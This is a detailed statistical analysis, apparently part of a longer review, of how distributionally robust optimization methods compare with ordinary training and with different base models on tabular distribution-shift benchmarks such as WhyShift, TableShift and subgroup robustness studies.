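Each method had a budget of 200 configurations, and the best was chosen using source validation data. The main text describes a search over every combination of MLP and DRO settings, but the appendix describes a narrower search that varied the DRO settings for only the ten best MLP configurations. With seven ambiguity set sizes, the narrower search would cover 70 combinations for chi-square DRO. It ensures that DRO uses MLP settings that work for ERM, but these may not be the best settings for DRO.

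The values on the grid matter too. For CVaR-DRO, $\alpha$ ran from 0.001 to 0.6. CVaR-DRO becomes ERM only at $\alpha = 1$, so tuning $\alpha$ on source validation data could not select ERM. Even at 0.6, the method ignored the easiest 40% of each batch. At 0.001, it trained on only the single worst example in each batch, because the largest batch had 256 examples and a thousandth of that is less than one example.

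### Seven highlighted shifts

The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The second column gives the share of the accuracy drop that Liu and colleagues, using XGBoost, attribute to the Y|X-shift.

| Source → target | Y\|X share | MLP by ERM | Chi-square DRO | CVaR-DRO | Chi-square DORO | CVaR-DORO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 89% | 68.9 ± 2.5 | 73.2 ± 2.2 | 71.7 ± 1.7 | 71.0 ± 10.2 | 72.4 ± 4.2 | 71.9 ± 3.4 |
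| Address, Mississippi → Hawaii | 82% | 76.4 ± 2.7 | 78.4 ± 0.2 | 78.3 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 0.0 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 78.5 ± 0.2 |
| Taxi, New York City → Bogotá | 100% | 73.8 ± 0.5 | 73.0 ± 1.1 | 73.8 ± 0.8 | 73.6 ± 0.7 | 74.3 ± 0.4 | – |
| Insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 62% | 66.4 ± 2.6 | 60.9 ± 1.7 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 ± 0.0 | 66.9 ± 0.9 | 65.8 ± 3.6 |
| Accidents, California → Oregon | 60% | 63.5 ± 0.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 | 64.8 ± 0.7 | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 63.9 ± 1.0 | – |
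| Insurance, New York 2010 → 2017 | 13% | 70.5 ± 0.5 | 64.2 ± 7.6 | 67.5 ± 2.7 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 70.7 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 4.0 |
| Income, young → old | 0% | 81.6 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 0.5 | 81.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 ± 1.2 | 81.0 ± 0.6 | 81.6 ± 0.2 |

Subtracting the MLP's accuracy gives the DRO gain in percentage points.

| Target | Chi-square DRO | CVaR-DRO | Chi-square DORO | CVaR-DORO | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
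| Puerto Rico | +4.3 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Hawaii | +2.0 | +1.9 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Bogotá | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | – |
| Louisiana | −5.5 | −4.7 | −7.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Oregon | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 | – |
| New York 2017 | −6.3 | −3.0 | −6.0 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Older Californians | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Of the 33 gains in the table, 17 are positive and 14 are negative, but ten of the positive ones are for Puerto Rico and Hawaii. On the other five targets, only CVaR-DORO usually beat ERM, and by at most half a point.

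In the table's caption, Liu and colleagues describe the standard deviations as the spread over ten runs of the best configuration, but in the text they describe them as the spread over the ten best configurations. The New York figures fit the caption better. Chi-square DRO's accuracy on the New York source data was 70.5% with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and a configuration with accuracy far below 70% would be unlikely to rank among the ten best on source data.

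If they are reruns, the difference between one chi-square model and one ordinary MLP in Puerto Rico has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.5^2+2.2^2}\approx3.3$ points. By the same calculation, the change from chi-square DRO is larger than one standard deviation in only two of the seven shifts, a rise of 4.3 points in Puerto Rico and a fall of 5.5 in Louisiana. Averaging over ten runs makes the standard deviation about three times smaller, so the rise in Puerto Rico is probably not due to random starting weights. But a single training run still has the full variation, and ten runs on Puerto Rico don't show how chi-square DRO would perform in South Dakota. Across the seven targets, chi-square DRO lowers accuracy by 0.9 points on average, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a moderate loss.

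The young-to-old shift is a surprising place for DRO to fail. The share of older people rises from 20% to 80%, so nobody in the target counts for more than four times as much as in the source. CVaR-DRO at $\alpha=0.25$ or below allows that much reweighting, and the grid included 0.2 and 0.1. The target was therefore inside some of the ambiguity sets on offer, yet CVaR-DRO came out 0.2 points below ERM. (Group DRO had less of a chance, since its groups were men and women and the shift was in age.)

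### The unstable runs in New York

Chi-square DRO did worst relative to the MLP on New York insurance data, where it was trained on 2010 and was 6.3 points less accurate than the MLP in 2017. Its standard deviation on the target was 7.6 points, against 0.5 for the MLP, which suggests that some runs failed outright. For example, nine runs with a source accuracy of 74.7% and one with 32.7% would reproduce the reported source figures, and nine at 66.7% and one at 41.4% would reproduce the target figures. The real pattern may have been different, but in this one the nine good runs would still be 3.8 points below the MLP on the target.

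Liu and colleagues mention a technical problem that may be to blame. Once the radius is large enough for some examples to get no weight, the worst-case weights for chi-square DRO are

$$q_i=\frac{\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\ell_j-\eta,\,0)},$$

and the program has to find the threshold $\eta$ that makes the distance from equal weights match the radius. It does this by bisection, testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer. In their training runs the search sometimes failed to converge, so they capped it at 2,500 steps. Fifty halvings normally pin a number down to about fifteen digits, which means a search still going after 2,500 has gone wrong, and the network then trains on whatever weights the last step produced. They don't link the problem to a particular dataset.

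Results in the appendix support the idea that bad runs exaggerated the loss. A chi-square model trained on the same New York data reached 77.3% on its source, close to the MLP's 78.0%, and averaged 1.6 points less than the MLP over 2014, 2017 and 2021. But instability can't explain all of the losses. Chi-square DORO was consistently bad in 2017, losing 6.0 points with a standard deviation of only 0.3.

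### Models that give everyone the same answer

In the first table, chi-square DORO's results have no spread in two states. It scored 78.6% in Hawaii and 59.4% in Louisiana every time, to one decimal place. This is unusual for a neural network, but it would happen if the model gave everyone the same answer, because its accuracy would then be the share of people for whom that answer is right.

If that is what happened, the gain in Hawaii and the loss in Louisiana both came from a model that ignored the features and predicted the more common outcome (presumably, for the address task, that the person hadn't moved). That prediction is right 78.6% of the time in Hawaii, two points better than an MLP that used the features, but only 59.4% of the time in Louisiana, seven points worse than the MLP. Chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO did only slightly better than this in Louisiana, at 60.9% and 61.7%.

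Macro-F1 looks like a good check. For each outcome, F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the share of cases correctly given that outcome, $FP$ the share wrongly given it and $FN$ the share wrongly denied it. Macro-F1 is the average over the two outcomes, so the rare one counts as much as the common one. If a model always predicts an outcome with share $p$, its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$ for that outcome and zero for the other, which gives

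$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

With $p=0.786$ this is 0.44. Liu and colleagues report macro-F1 only as averages over all 50 targets, not for Hawaii alone. For models trained in Mississippi, the average was 0.583 for the MLP trained with ERM, 0.565 for CVaR-DRO, 0.536 for Group DRO, 0.514 for chi-square DRO, 0.505 for chi-square DORO and 0.500 for CVaR-DORO. All five robust methods did worse than ERM but well above the roughly 0.42 that a constant answer would score.

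The macro-F1 figures don't rule out constant models in the accuracy tables, because the two sets of figures can't describe the same fitted models. With two outcomes, macro-F1 never exceeds accuracy. (If $E$ is the share of errors and $t$ the share of all cases correctly predicted to have one outcome, that outcome's F1 is $2t/(2t+E)$, which is concave in $t$. The average of the two F1s is therefore highest when the correct predictions split evenly between the outcomes, and it then equals the accuracy.) Yet for CVaR-DRO trained on Nebraska, the lowest accuracy in any state is 52.3% and the lowest macro-F1 is 0.603. Presumably source validation selected models by accuracy for one set of tables and by macro-F1 for the other, and selecting by macro-F1 would exclude constant models wherever there was an alternative.

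The accuracy figures are better evidence that some models gave a constant answer, because a constant answer scores the same on a given set of targets wherever the model was trained. In the address task, chi-square DORO, CVaR-DORO and Group DRO trained on Mississippi all averaged 72.7% over the 50 targets, with worst-domain accuracies of 64.7%, 64.7% and 64.5%. Both DORO methods trained on Pennsylvania also averaged 72.7%, with worst-domain accuracies of 64.7% and 64.9%. The ordinary MLP trained with ERM on New York or California averaged 72.7% too, so the problem wasn't limited to DRO. Such close agreement would be unlikely if all of these models had learned something from the features.

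The pattern is clearer in the insurance task. Chi-square DORO trained separately on Florida, Texas and Nebraska, CVaR-DORO trained on Nebraska, and Group DRO trained on Indiana all averaged about 70% accuracy over the targets, with a worst-domain accuracy of exactly 43.6%. Group DRO's reported macro-F1 also matches the formula, which gives 0.419 on the source, where accuracy was 72.2%, and 0.304 on the worst target.

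So the two-point gain in Hawaii very likely came from a model that gave everyone the same answer, which happened to score well there. CVaR-DORO's good result in Louisiana also looks fragile. It scored 66.9% there in the main results, half a point above the MLP, but in the appendix the same method trained on the same state appears to have given everyone the same answer.

The 4.3-point gain in Puerto Rico may come partly from models predicting high incomes less often. Only 10.6% of the people in Puerto Rico's data earn more than $50,000, compared with 41.1% in California. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right 89.4% of the time, far better than any of the 22 methods. The DRO models weren't doing that, since they scored between 71% and 73.2%. But any change in training that made a network less likely to predict a high income would have raised its accuracy in Puerto Rico, whether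 or not it had learned anything more durable about who earns what.

### Averages over many targets

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues average accuracy over every available target for each of the 22 settings, so the results depend less on any single target. The next table shows the difference in target accuracy between each DRO method and the MLP, averaged over the sources in each task.

| Task | Sources | Targets per source | Chi-square DRO | CVaR-DRO | Chi-square DORO | CVaR-DORO | Group DRO |
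|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, other states | 4 | 50 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Address, other states | 4 | 50 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Insurance, other states | 4 | 50 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −6.1 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Accidents, other states | 4 | 13 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 | – |
| Taxi, other cities | 2 | 3 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.2 | – |
| Insurance, later years | 2 | 3 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −7.5 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
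| Income, young → old | 2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Mean over settings | 22 | | −0.4 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

DRO had higher accuracy in 32 of the 104 comparisons summarised in this table and lower accuracy in 68. The losses for chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO are small and could be noise, since the appendix gives the spread across targets but not across runs. The large losses are nearly all in the insurance task, where the DORO methods and Group DRO sometimes collapsed. CVaR-DORO's result depends the most on which settings are included. It was the best of the five methods in the highlighted shifts, with a mean gain of 1.0, but it had a mean loss of 1.2 over all 22 settings.

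DRO's gains and losses on the highlighted targets were much larger than its averages over all 50 targets. Chi-square DRO trained on Nebraska lost 5.5 points in Louisiana but only 0.6 on average. Trained on Mississippi, it gained 2.0 points in Hawaii and 0.3 on average. California was also a favourable source for DRO on the income task. All five DRO methods trained there beat the MLP on average, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. When Liu and colleagues trained on Connecticut, Massachusetts or South Dakota instead, DRO did worse than the MLP in 14 of the 15 comparisons and gained 0.2 points in the other.

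DRO did best when trained on taxi rides in Bogotá and tested on three other cities. All four methods beat the MLP's 70.0% accuracy, chi-square DRO by 2.2 points, CVaR-DRO by 3.4, chi-square DORO by 3.3 and CVaR-DORO by 4.3. Macro-F1 also rose, from 0.684 to between 0.693 and 0.752, so the gains don't come from predicting the most common class more often. The Bogotá data had only 3,063 rides. With New York City as the source, which had plenty of data, the changes ranged from −0.9 to +0.2 points. One small source and three targets can't establish that DRO suits small datasets, and Mississippi and Nebraska were small too. DRO also helped with a larger source of 8,000 accidents in Texas, where all four methods beat the MLP's average of 73.0% over 13 other states by 1.3 to 1.9 points and raised macro-F1.

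Liu and colleagues conclude that, averaged over targets, DRO does no better than its ERM counterpart. They suggest that the worst cases in existing ambiguity sets rarely occur in practice. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) goes further and calls robust methods ineffective against real shifts in tabular data. This is a fair description of the average, but it leaves out how much the effect varies and that different tuning might have helped. All these figures come from tuning on source validation data, and DRO did noticeably better in Puerto Rico when labelled target data guided the tuning.

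### The worst target

DRO is designed to protect against the worst case, so average accuracy is arguably the wrong test for it. WhyShift reports worst-domain accuracy for the 16 of the 22 settings that have 13 or 50 targets. The ordinary MLP had plenty of room for improvement on this measure. When trained on Californian incomes, it averaged 76.4% over the targets and 68.3% on the worst of them. In the insurance task, its worst-domain accuracy was below 57% whichever source it was trained on.

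DRO didn't reliably improve worst-domain accuracy. The mean change was −0.5 points for chi-square DRO, −0.8 for CVaR-DRO, −3.5 for chi-square DORO, −2.1 for CVaR-DORO and, over the 12 census settings, −1.4 for Group DRO. ERM was ahead in 50 of the 76 comparisons and DRO in 23. For all five methods, the mean drop in accuracy was larger on the worst target than on the average target, which is the opposite of what DRO is meant to achieve.

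A state where the relation between features and outcome is different may not resemble any of the reweightings that training covered, so this is less of a contradiction than it sounds.

In a few settings DRO raised worst-domain accuracy, as its designers intended. Chi-square DRO trained on insurance data from Indiana raised it from 56.7% to 62.4%, while average accuracy over the 50 targets fell from 76.2% to 75.5%, a trade many people would accept. Group DRO trained on Californian incomes raised the worst case by 4.3 points and the average by 1.3. Chi-square DRO trained on Californian accidents raised the worst case by 4.5 points and the average by 1.6. But on accidents in Florida, with the same method, task and tuning budget, the worst case fell by 7.8 points and the average by 4.8. Source accuracy did not reveal this drop, since the two Florida models were within 0.1 points of each other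 on Floridian data.

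## Does the base model matter more than the ambiguity set?

In WhyShift, the base model usually mattered more than the ambiguity set. When Liu and colleagues trained six base models by ERM and tested them on the seven highlighted shifts, the best and worst typically differed by about 5 points in target accuracy. The DRO methods, which all used the same MLP, typically differed by about 1 point. The gap is smaller when three base models and three DRO methods are compared across all 22 settings, with typical differences of about 2 points and 1 point respectively.

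### Six base models trained by ERM

The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations, for the same source-target pairs as before.

| Target | Logistic regression | SVM | MLP | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 73.2 ± 0.2 | 67.0 ± 0.9 | 68.9 ± 2.5 | 72.9 ± 0.4 | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 71.7 ± 0.6 |
| Hawaii | 76.9 ± 2.6 | 76.9 ± 0.3 | 76.4 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 0.3 | 71.3 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |
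| Bogotá | 73.7 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 0.6 | 73.8 ± 0.5 | 73.4 ± 0.8 | 72.7 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.7 |
| Louisiana | 66.3 ± 1.4 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 2.6 | 68.3 ± 0.4 | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 70.1 ± 0.3 |
| Oregon | 67.7 ± 0.3 | 65.5 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 0.8 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 65.4 ± 0.4 | 65.4 ± 0.3 |
| New York 2017 | 66.7 ± 2.4 | 67.4 ± 0.9 | 70.5 ± 0.5 | 70.6 ± 0.3 | 71.8 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.2 |
| Older Californians | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 79.5 ± 0.7 | 81.6 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 0.1 | 82.4 ± 0.0 | 81.6 ± 0.0 |

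No base model is best on every target, and every one except the random forest is worst on at least one. XGBoost scores 3.8 points higher than logistic regression in Louisiana but 5.7 points lower in Hawaii.

Logistic regression's result in Hawaii is less impressive than it looks. It averaged 72.7% over the 50 targets and scored 64.8% on the worst of them, almost exactly what a constant answer would score, so it was probably giving nearly everyone the same answer. XGBoost evidently made more use of the features. That lowered its accuracy in Hawaii, but it was 0.8 points ahead of logistic regression over all 50 targets.

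The Oregon result is similarly misleading. Logistic regression trained on Californian accidents beats XGBoost by 2.3 points in Oregon, but over all 13 target states it trails XGBoost by 9.7 points (70.1% against 79.8%).

### Comparing the ranges

In the notation used for the DRO gain, the two ranges are

$$R_{\text{base}}=\max_b A(\text{ERM},b)-\min_b A(\text{ERM},b),\qquad R_{\text{DRO}}=\max_m A(m,\text{MLP})-\min_m A(m,\text{MLP}),$$

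where $b$ runs over the six base models and $m$ over the DRO methods. The table gives both ranges in percentage points. Its last column adds ERM to the DRO methods, since the choice between ERM and DRO is one that people actually face.

| Target | Six base models, ERM | DRO methods on the MLP | ERM and DRO methods on the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | 6.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Hawaii | 5.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
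| Bogotá | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Louisiana | 5.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Oregon | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| New York 2017 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Older Californians | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Median | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The range across base models is larger than the range across methods on the MLP for five of the seven targets, whether or not ERM is counted among those methods. The exceptions are Louisiana and New York in 2017, where the DRO ranges are wide because a method failed. In Louisiana, chi-square DORO apparently predicted the same outcome for everyone, and in New York some runs of chi-square DRO seem to have collapsed. Choosing among the five DRO methods by source accuracy would have avoided both failures, because CVaR-DORO had the highest source accuracy on both shifts. It also had the highest target accuracy on both.

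The unequal numbers of methods matter little, because if accuracies followed a normal distribution, the expected range of six would be only about 9% wider than that of five. A bigger problem is that the base models are far more varied than the DRO methods. Logistic regression and XGBoost have very little in common, while all five DRO methods reweight the training data, and two of them are versions of two others. None of them moves the training examples, as Wasserstein DRO does. A more varied collection of ambiguity sets might have produced a wider range of accuracies.

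Noise has the opposite effect, because it widens the range of the less stable methods. In Puerto Rico the standard deviations of the DRO methods run from 1.7 to 10.2 points. If these are spreads over ten runs, chance alone could easily produce a 2.2-point range among five equally good methods. The base models are mostly steadier, and chance can't plausibly explain the 6.2-point gap between logistic regression and the SVM.

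Liu and colleagues used DRO only with the MLP, so they tested 11 of the 36 possible combinations of six base models and six objectives (ERM and the five forms of DRO).

The experiments on XGBoost also varied the training method, but used methods for imbalanced data and fairness instead of DRO. Most made little difference. Reweighting the predefined groups so that each had equal influence changed XGBoost's target accuracy by less than a percentage point in all seven shifts. But discarding training examples until the two outcomes were equally common cut accuracy from 71.7% to 64.9% in Puerto Rico, and from 81.6% to 68.5% on older Californians. Both losses are larger than the range across base models on the same shift. A drastic enough change in training method can therefore matter more than the base model. The loss in Puerto Rico makes sense, since few people there have high incomes and balancing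 the outcomes makes a model predict high incomes more often.

### All 22 settings

The next table averages target accuracy over every available target and then over the sources in each task.

| Task | Logistic regression | SVM | MLP | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, other states | 76.5 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Address, other states | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
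| Insurance, other states | 74.6 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| Accidents, other states | 72.1 | 70.4 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Taxi, other cities | 72.7 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| Insurance, later years | 68.4 | 68.4 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Income, young → old | 80.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 81.0 |
| Mean over settings | 73.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 76.7 |

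The XGBoost figures exclude the Californian income setting, where Liu and colleagues report an average of 72.5% with a spread of only 0.4 points across the 50 targets. Every other base model has a spread of about 2 points or more, and XGBoost with reweighted groups scored 77.4%, so the reported figure is probably a misprint.

Trees do better here than in the seven highlighted shifts. LightGBM beat the MLP in 18 of the 22 settings, tied in one and lost in three, with a mean lead of 2.0 points. More than half of that lead comes from the four accident settings, where LightGBM was about 7 points ahead. In the other 18 settings, it led by 0.9 points on average. That is still better than DRO, since every form of DRO did worse on average than the same MLP.

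On the income task, the choice of base model hardly mattered as long as it wasn't the SVM. The other five base models each averaged between 76.5% and 77.0% accuracy, and changing the objective on the MLP moved accuracy by at least as much as the difference between them. The claim that the base model matters more therefore holds much more strongly for the accident task than for the income task, even though people cite the income task most often.

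In 15 of the 22 settings, the accuracy range across the six base models is larger than the range across the DRO methods, whether or not the suspect figure is included. The median range is about 3.6 points for the base models and 2.0 points for the DRO methods. Six of the seven exceptions are insurance settings, and in all seven a DORO method had or tied for the lowest accuracy.

A stricter comparison uses three methods on each side and leaves out the ones that did badly. It compares the range across base models (logistic regression, the MLP and LightGBM, all trained by ERM) with the range across training objectives (the MLP trained by ERM, chi-square DRO and CVaR-DRO). The base models have the wider range in 17 of the 22 settings, but the median ranges are only 2.1 points for the base models and 1.2 for the objectives. Three of the five exceptions are income settings. This is probably a fairer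 estimate than 5.1 against 1.3, because neither side depends on a method that few people would choose after seeing its source accuracy.

The base model also mattered more for accuracy on the worst target. In the 16 settings with at least 13 targets, LightGBM's worst-domain accuracy was 2.2 points higher than the MLP's on average, and higher in ten of them. None of the DRO methods raised the MLP's worst-domain accuracy on average. On this evidence, switching from an MLP to LightGBM and keeping ERM would have protected the worst-off state better than applying DRO to the MLP.

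### Choosing a base model from source data

A wide range means that the choice matters, but not that anyone can make the right choice in advance. The next table shows the result of picking the base model with the highest source accuracy. Its last column gives $R^2$, the squared correlation between source and target accuracy across all the fitted configurations of the 22 methods. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that target accuracy was a straight-line function of source accuracy, and an $R^2$ of 0 would mean no linear relation.

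| Target | Best on the source | Its target accuracy | Best on the target | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico | XGBoost | 71.7 | Logistic regression, 73.2 | 0.19 |
| Hawaii | Random forest | 72.0 | Logistic regression and SVM, 76.9 | 0.37 |
| Bogotá | XGBoost | 73.0 | SVM, 74.9 | 0.51 |
| Louisiana | XGBoost | 70.1 | XGBoost, 70.1 | 0.38 |
| Oregon | LightGBM and XGBoost | 65.4 | Logistic regression, 67.7 | 0.04 |
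| New York 2017 | LightGBM | 71.8 | LightGBM, 71.8 | 0.75 |
| Older Californians | LightGBM | 82.4 | LightGBM, 82.4 | 0.84 |

A tree ensemble had the highest source accuracy in all seven shifts, but the highest target accuracy in only three. Choosing by source accuracy would have given a target accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than the best choice in hindsight. It worked for the two shifts where changes in the mix of people caused most of the accuracy loss, and these two also had the highest $R^2$ between source and target accuracy. That relation was much weaker where Y|X-shifts dominated, so neither the right base model nor the right objective could be found reliably from source data.

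Tree ensembles also lost at least as much accuracy as other models between source and target. Liu and colleagues suggest the trees do well on targets simply because they fit the source better. If so, the base model matters mainly because it affects ordinary predictive accuracy, which people can measure without knowing anything about the target.

### Crossing base models with ambiguity sets

To separate the effects of the base model and the ambiguity set properly, a study has to fit several ambiguity sets to several base models. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the WhyShift paper, does this. Its July 2024 revision covered five datasets and 60,000 configurations, and its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The paper was in its second round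 of review at *Management Science* when Namkoong (2025), one of its four authors, listed it in his CV.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model class and hyperparameter selection affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius, and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The abstract supports this order of importance but doesn't show how much more the base model matters, because it gives neither accuracies for each base model nor a separate figure for DRO on LightGBM.

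Namkoong's talk slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe an analysis of 10,000 DRO models based on trees, linear models and MLPs. A linear regression relates their target performance to the model class, the type of distance, the radius, the share of the shift due to Y|X, and the type of validation. It includes a separate baseline for each task and state, so that easy test settings don't inflate a method's estimated effect. Model class was the most important factor. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent across the income and insurance tasks, and DRO was unreliable even on the worst state.

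This is better evidence than the ranges from 2023 because the comparison no longer depends on one MLP. But the regression's results still depend on which configurations were included. If all the radii were small, for example, the radius would appear unimportant. And some ambiguity sets may have been available for only some of the base models, as in the dro library, which would make it harder to separate the effect of the set from the effect of the model.

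Some of Namkoong's own results suggest that an ambiguity set designed for a particular shift can matter a good deal. He and his colleagues kept the base model fixed as an SVM and changed which variables the worst case could alter. In one experiment they trained on people under 25, tested on older people, and allowed changes only in the features that differed most between age groups. In another they trained on insurance data from Nebraska and tested in Louisiana, where the relation between income and insurance had changed most. Performance in both experiments varied a lot with the choice of variables.

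Choosing the variables well requires some knowledge of the shift, which standard CVaR or chi-square DRO doesn't use. Standard sets may make little difference because none is close to the real shift, and a set aimed at the right variables could make a bigger difference. The finding that the base model matters more applies to the sets that researchers have mostly used.

The same slides include an indirect test of DRO with tree ensembles. Namkoong and his colleagues took the worst-case distribution that KL-DRO had found for the insurance task and trained LightGBM and XGBoost on it. Accuracy in the worst of the 50 target states rose, but overall target accuracy fell a lot. Robust boosting instead recalculates the weights as the ensemble grows, so this test doesn't settle how well DRO would work if applied directly to LightGBM.

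### The part played by tuning

A robust network has many hyperparameters besides the radius, and they can change the result more than the radius does. Liu and colleagues' grid for the MLP varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01, the batch size from 64 to 256, and the number of passes through the training data from 50 to 200. With 20,000 training examples, the shortest run takes about 3,900 gradient steps and the longest 62,500. The learning rate can also make each step up to a hundred times larger. The networks in this grid may therefore range from ones that have barely learned anything to ones that have learned the noise in their training data.

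DRO is more sensitive to these settings than ERM. With a small $\alpha$, CVaR-DRO computes each step from only a few examples, so the step's direction depends heavily on which examples are in the batch. A learning rate that suits ERM may then be too high. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of their DRO methods varied widely with the configuration, on both source and target. They suggest that this is because DRO perturbs the training distribution without any information about the target.

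The range of radii was also wide enough to affect the results. For chi-square DRO, the penalty on uneven losses grows with the square root of the radius, at least while every example keeps some weight. The grid ran from 0.01 to 0.6, so the penalty at the largest radius was nearly eight times the penalty at the smallest. But a model trained for distributions far from the source will usually do worse on the source, so validation on source data will tend to reject it. The chosen model is therefore likely to have a small radius, where DRO is closest to ERM. This would help explain why the radius had less effect than the base model, since nothing comparable keeps a chosen XGBoost model close to logistic regression.

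Source validation is also imprecise when the validation set is small. With 20,000 validation examples and an accuracy of about 81%, the standard error is roughly 0.3 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Nebraska had about 1,270 validation examples and Mississippi about 1,060, which gives standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 points. When someone picks the best of 200 configurations with errors that large, much of its lead may be due to chance.

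But more validation data from the source wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that models with the same source accuracy can perform quite differently on the target. The ordinary MLP and the one trained by CVaR-DRO both scored 80.9% on Californians, but in Puerto Rico the ordinary MLP scored 68.9% and the CVaR-DRO one 71.7%. Repeated runs of the ordinary MLP also varied more in Puerto Rico, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points compared with 0.4 in California.

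### Tuning on labelled target data

Liu and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a configuration for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian data, picking the configuration with the highest average accuracy, the smallest difference in performance between subgroups, or the highest accuracy on the worst subgroup. Their results did not differ significantly. The fourth, oracle validation, substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles.

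Namkoong also concludes from the later analysis that the validation method matters a lot. That analysis compared validation by average accuracy with validation by the worst case. In Puerto Rico, the choice between them made little difference. Both findings can hold if the effect varies between shifts, but they leave some doubt about how much can be gained without target labels.

DRO does better with oracle validation than with source validation, which suggests that source validation failed to select some good configurations. But this isn't evidence that DRO is better than other methods, because the tree ensembles also improved.

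Any method whose results vary widely would show some of this improvement. Suppose the target accuracies of 200 configurations are normally distributed and unrelated to source accuracy. Picking the best configuration instead of an arbitrary one then gains about 2.7 standard deviations, which is 2.7 points if the standard deviation is 1 point and about 8 points if it is 3. Tuning on target data can therefore help more when a method is very sensitive to its settings. But the methods for imbalanced data also varied widely between configurations, and Liu and colleagues found that tuning them on target data didn't help much, perhaps because most of the variation came from unusually bad configurations.

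Puerto Rico also complicates this test because a model can gain accuracy there simply by predicting fewer high incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would score poorly in source validation, since it would be correct for only 59% of Californians, but would score well in oracle validation by accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding a model whose share of high-income predictions suits Puerto Rico. Raising an existing model's probability threshold for predicting a high income would be a simpler way to achieve this. Scoring the configurations by macro-F1 as well would help to show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

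Anyone who has labelled target data can also train on it. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the 20,000 Californians and retrained logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost. Choosing the 250 at random was less effective than choosing them from the part of the population where the relation between features and income differed most from California's. Finding that part of the population required labelled data from Puerto Rico, and the experiment covered only one target.

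## Do other benchmarks on tabular data agree?

DRO gives no reliable gain on tabular data in other benchmarks either. In TableShift, DRO beat ERM on the same kind of neural network in five of 15 tasks, lost in five and tied in five. TableShift provides weaker evidence than WhyShift that the base model matters more than the choice between DRO and ERM, because only one of three kinds of boosted tree clearly outperformed the MLP. The benchmarks' results differ most on whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy well.

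### Accuracy on subgroups

In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 methods on eight datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The datasets ranged from 1,000 German credit applicants to 499,000 American census records. For each dataset, they used two attributes, usually race and sex, to define four groups, then measured accuracy overall and in the worst group. The training and test data came from the same population, so the study tested whether DRO works better for existing groups but did not test it on data from a new state.

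They trained MLPs with seven robust objectives, including chi-square DRO, CVaR-DRO, the DORO version of each, and Group DRO. They also trained four kinds of tree ensemble with ordinary objectives, which do nothing to protect any group. On all eight datasets, the trees matched or beat the robust networks on both overall and worst-group accuracy. On three of the four largest, XGBoost was significantly better than chi-square DRO and Group DRO on both measures. Only CVaR-DORO on Adult, an older income dataset, and a fairness method on a crime dataset reached higher worst-group accuracy than the trees. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both occurred at settings that reduced overall accuracy somewhat.

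The main text plots these results with confidence intervals but doesn't give the gaps in percentage points. Those three datasets have between 169,000 and 499,000 records each, so a statistically significant gap could still be small.

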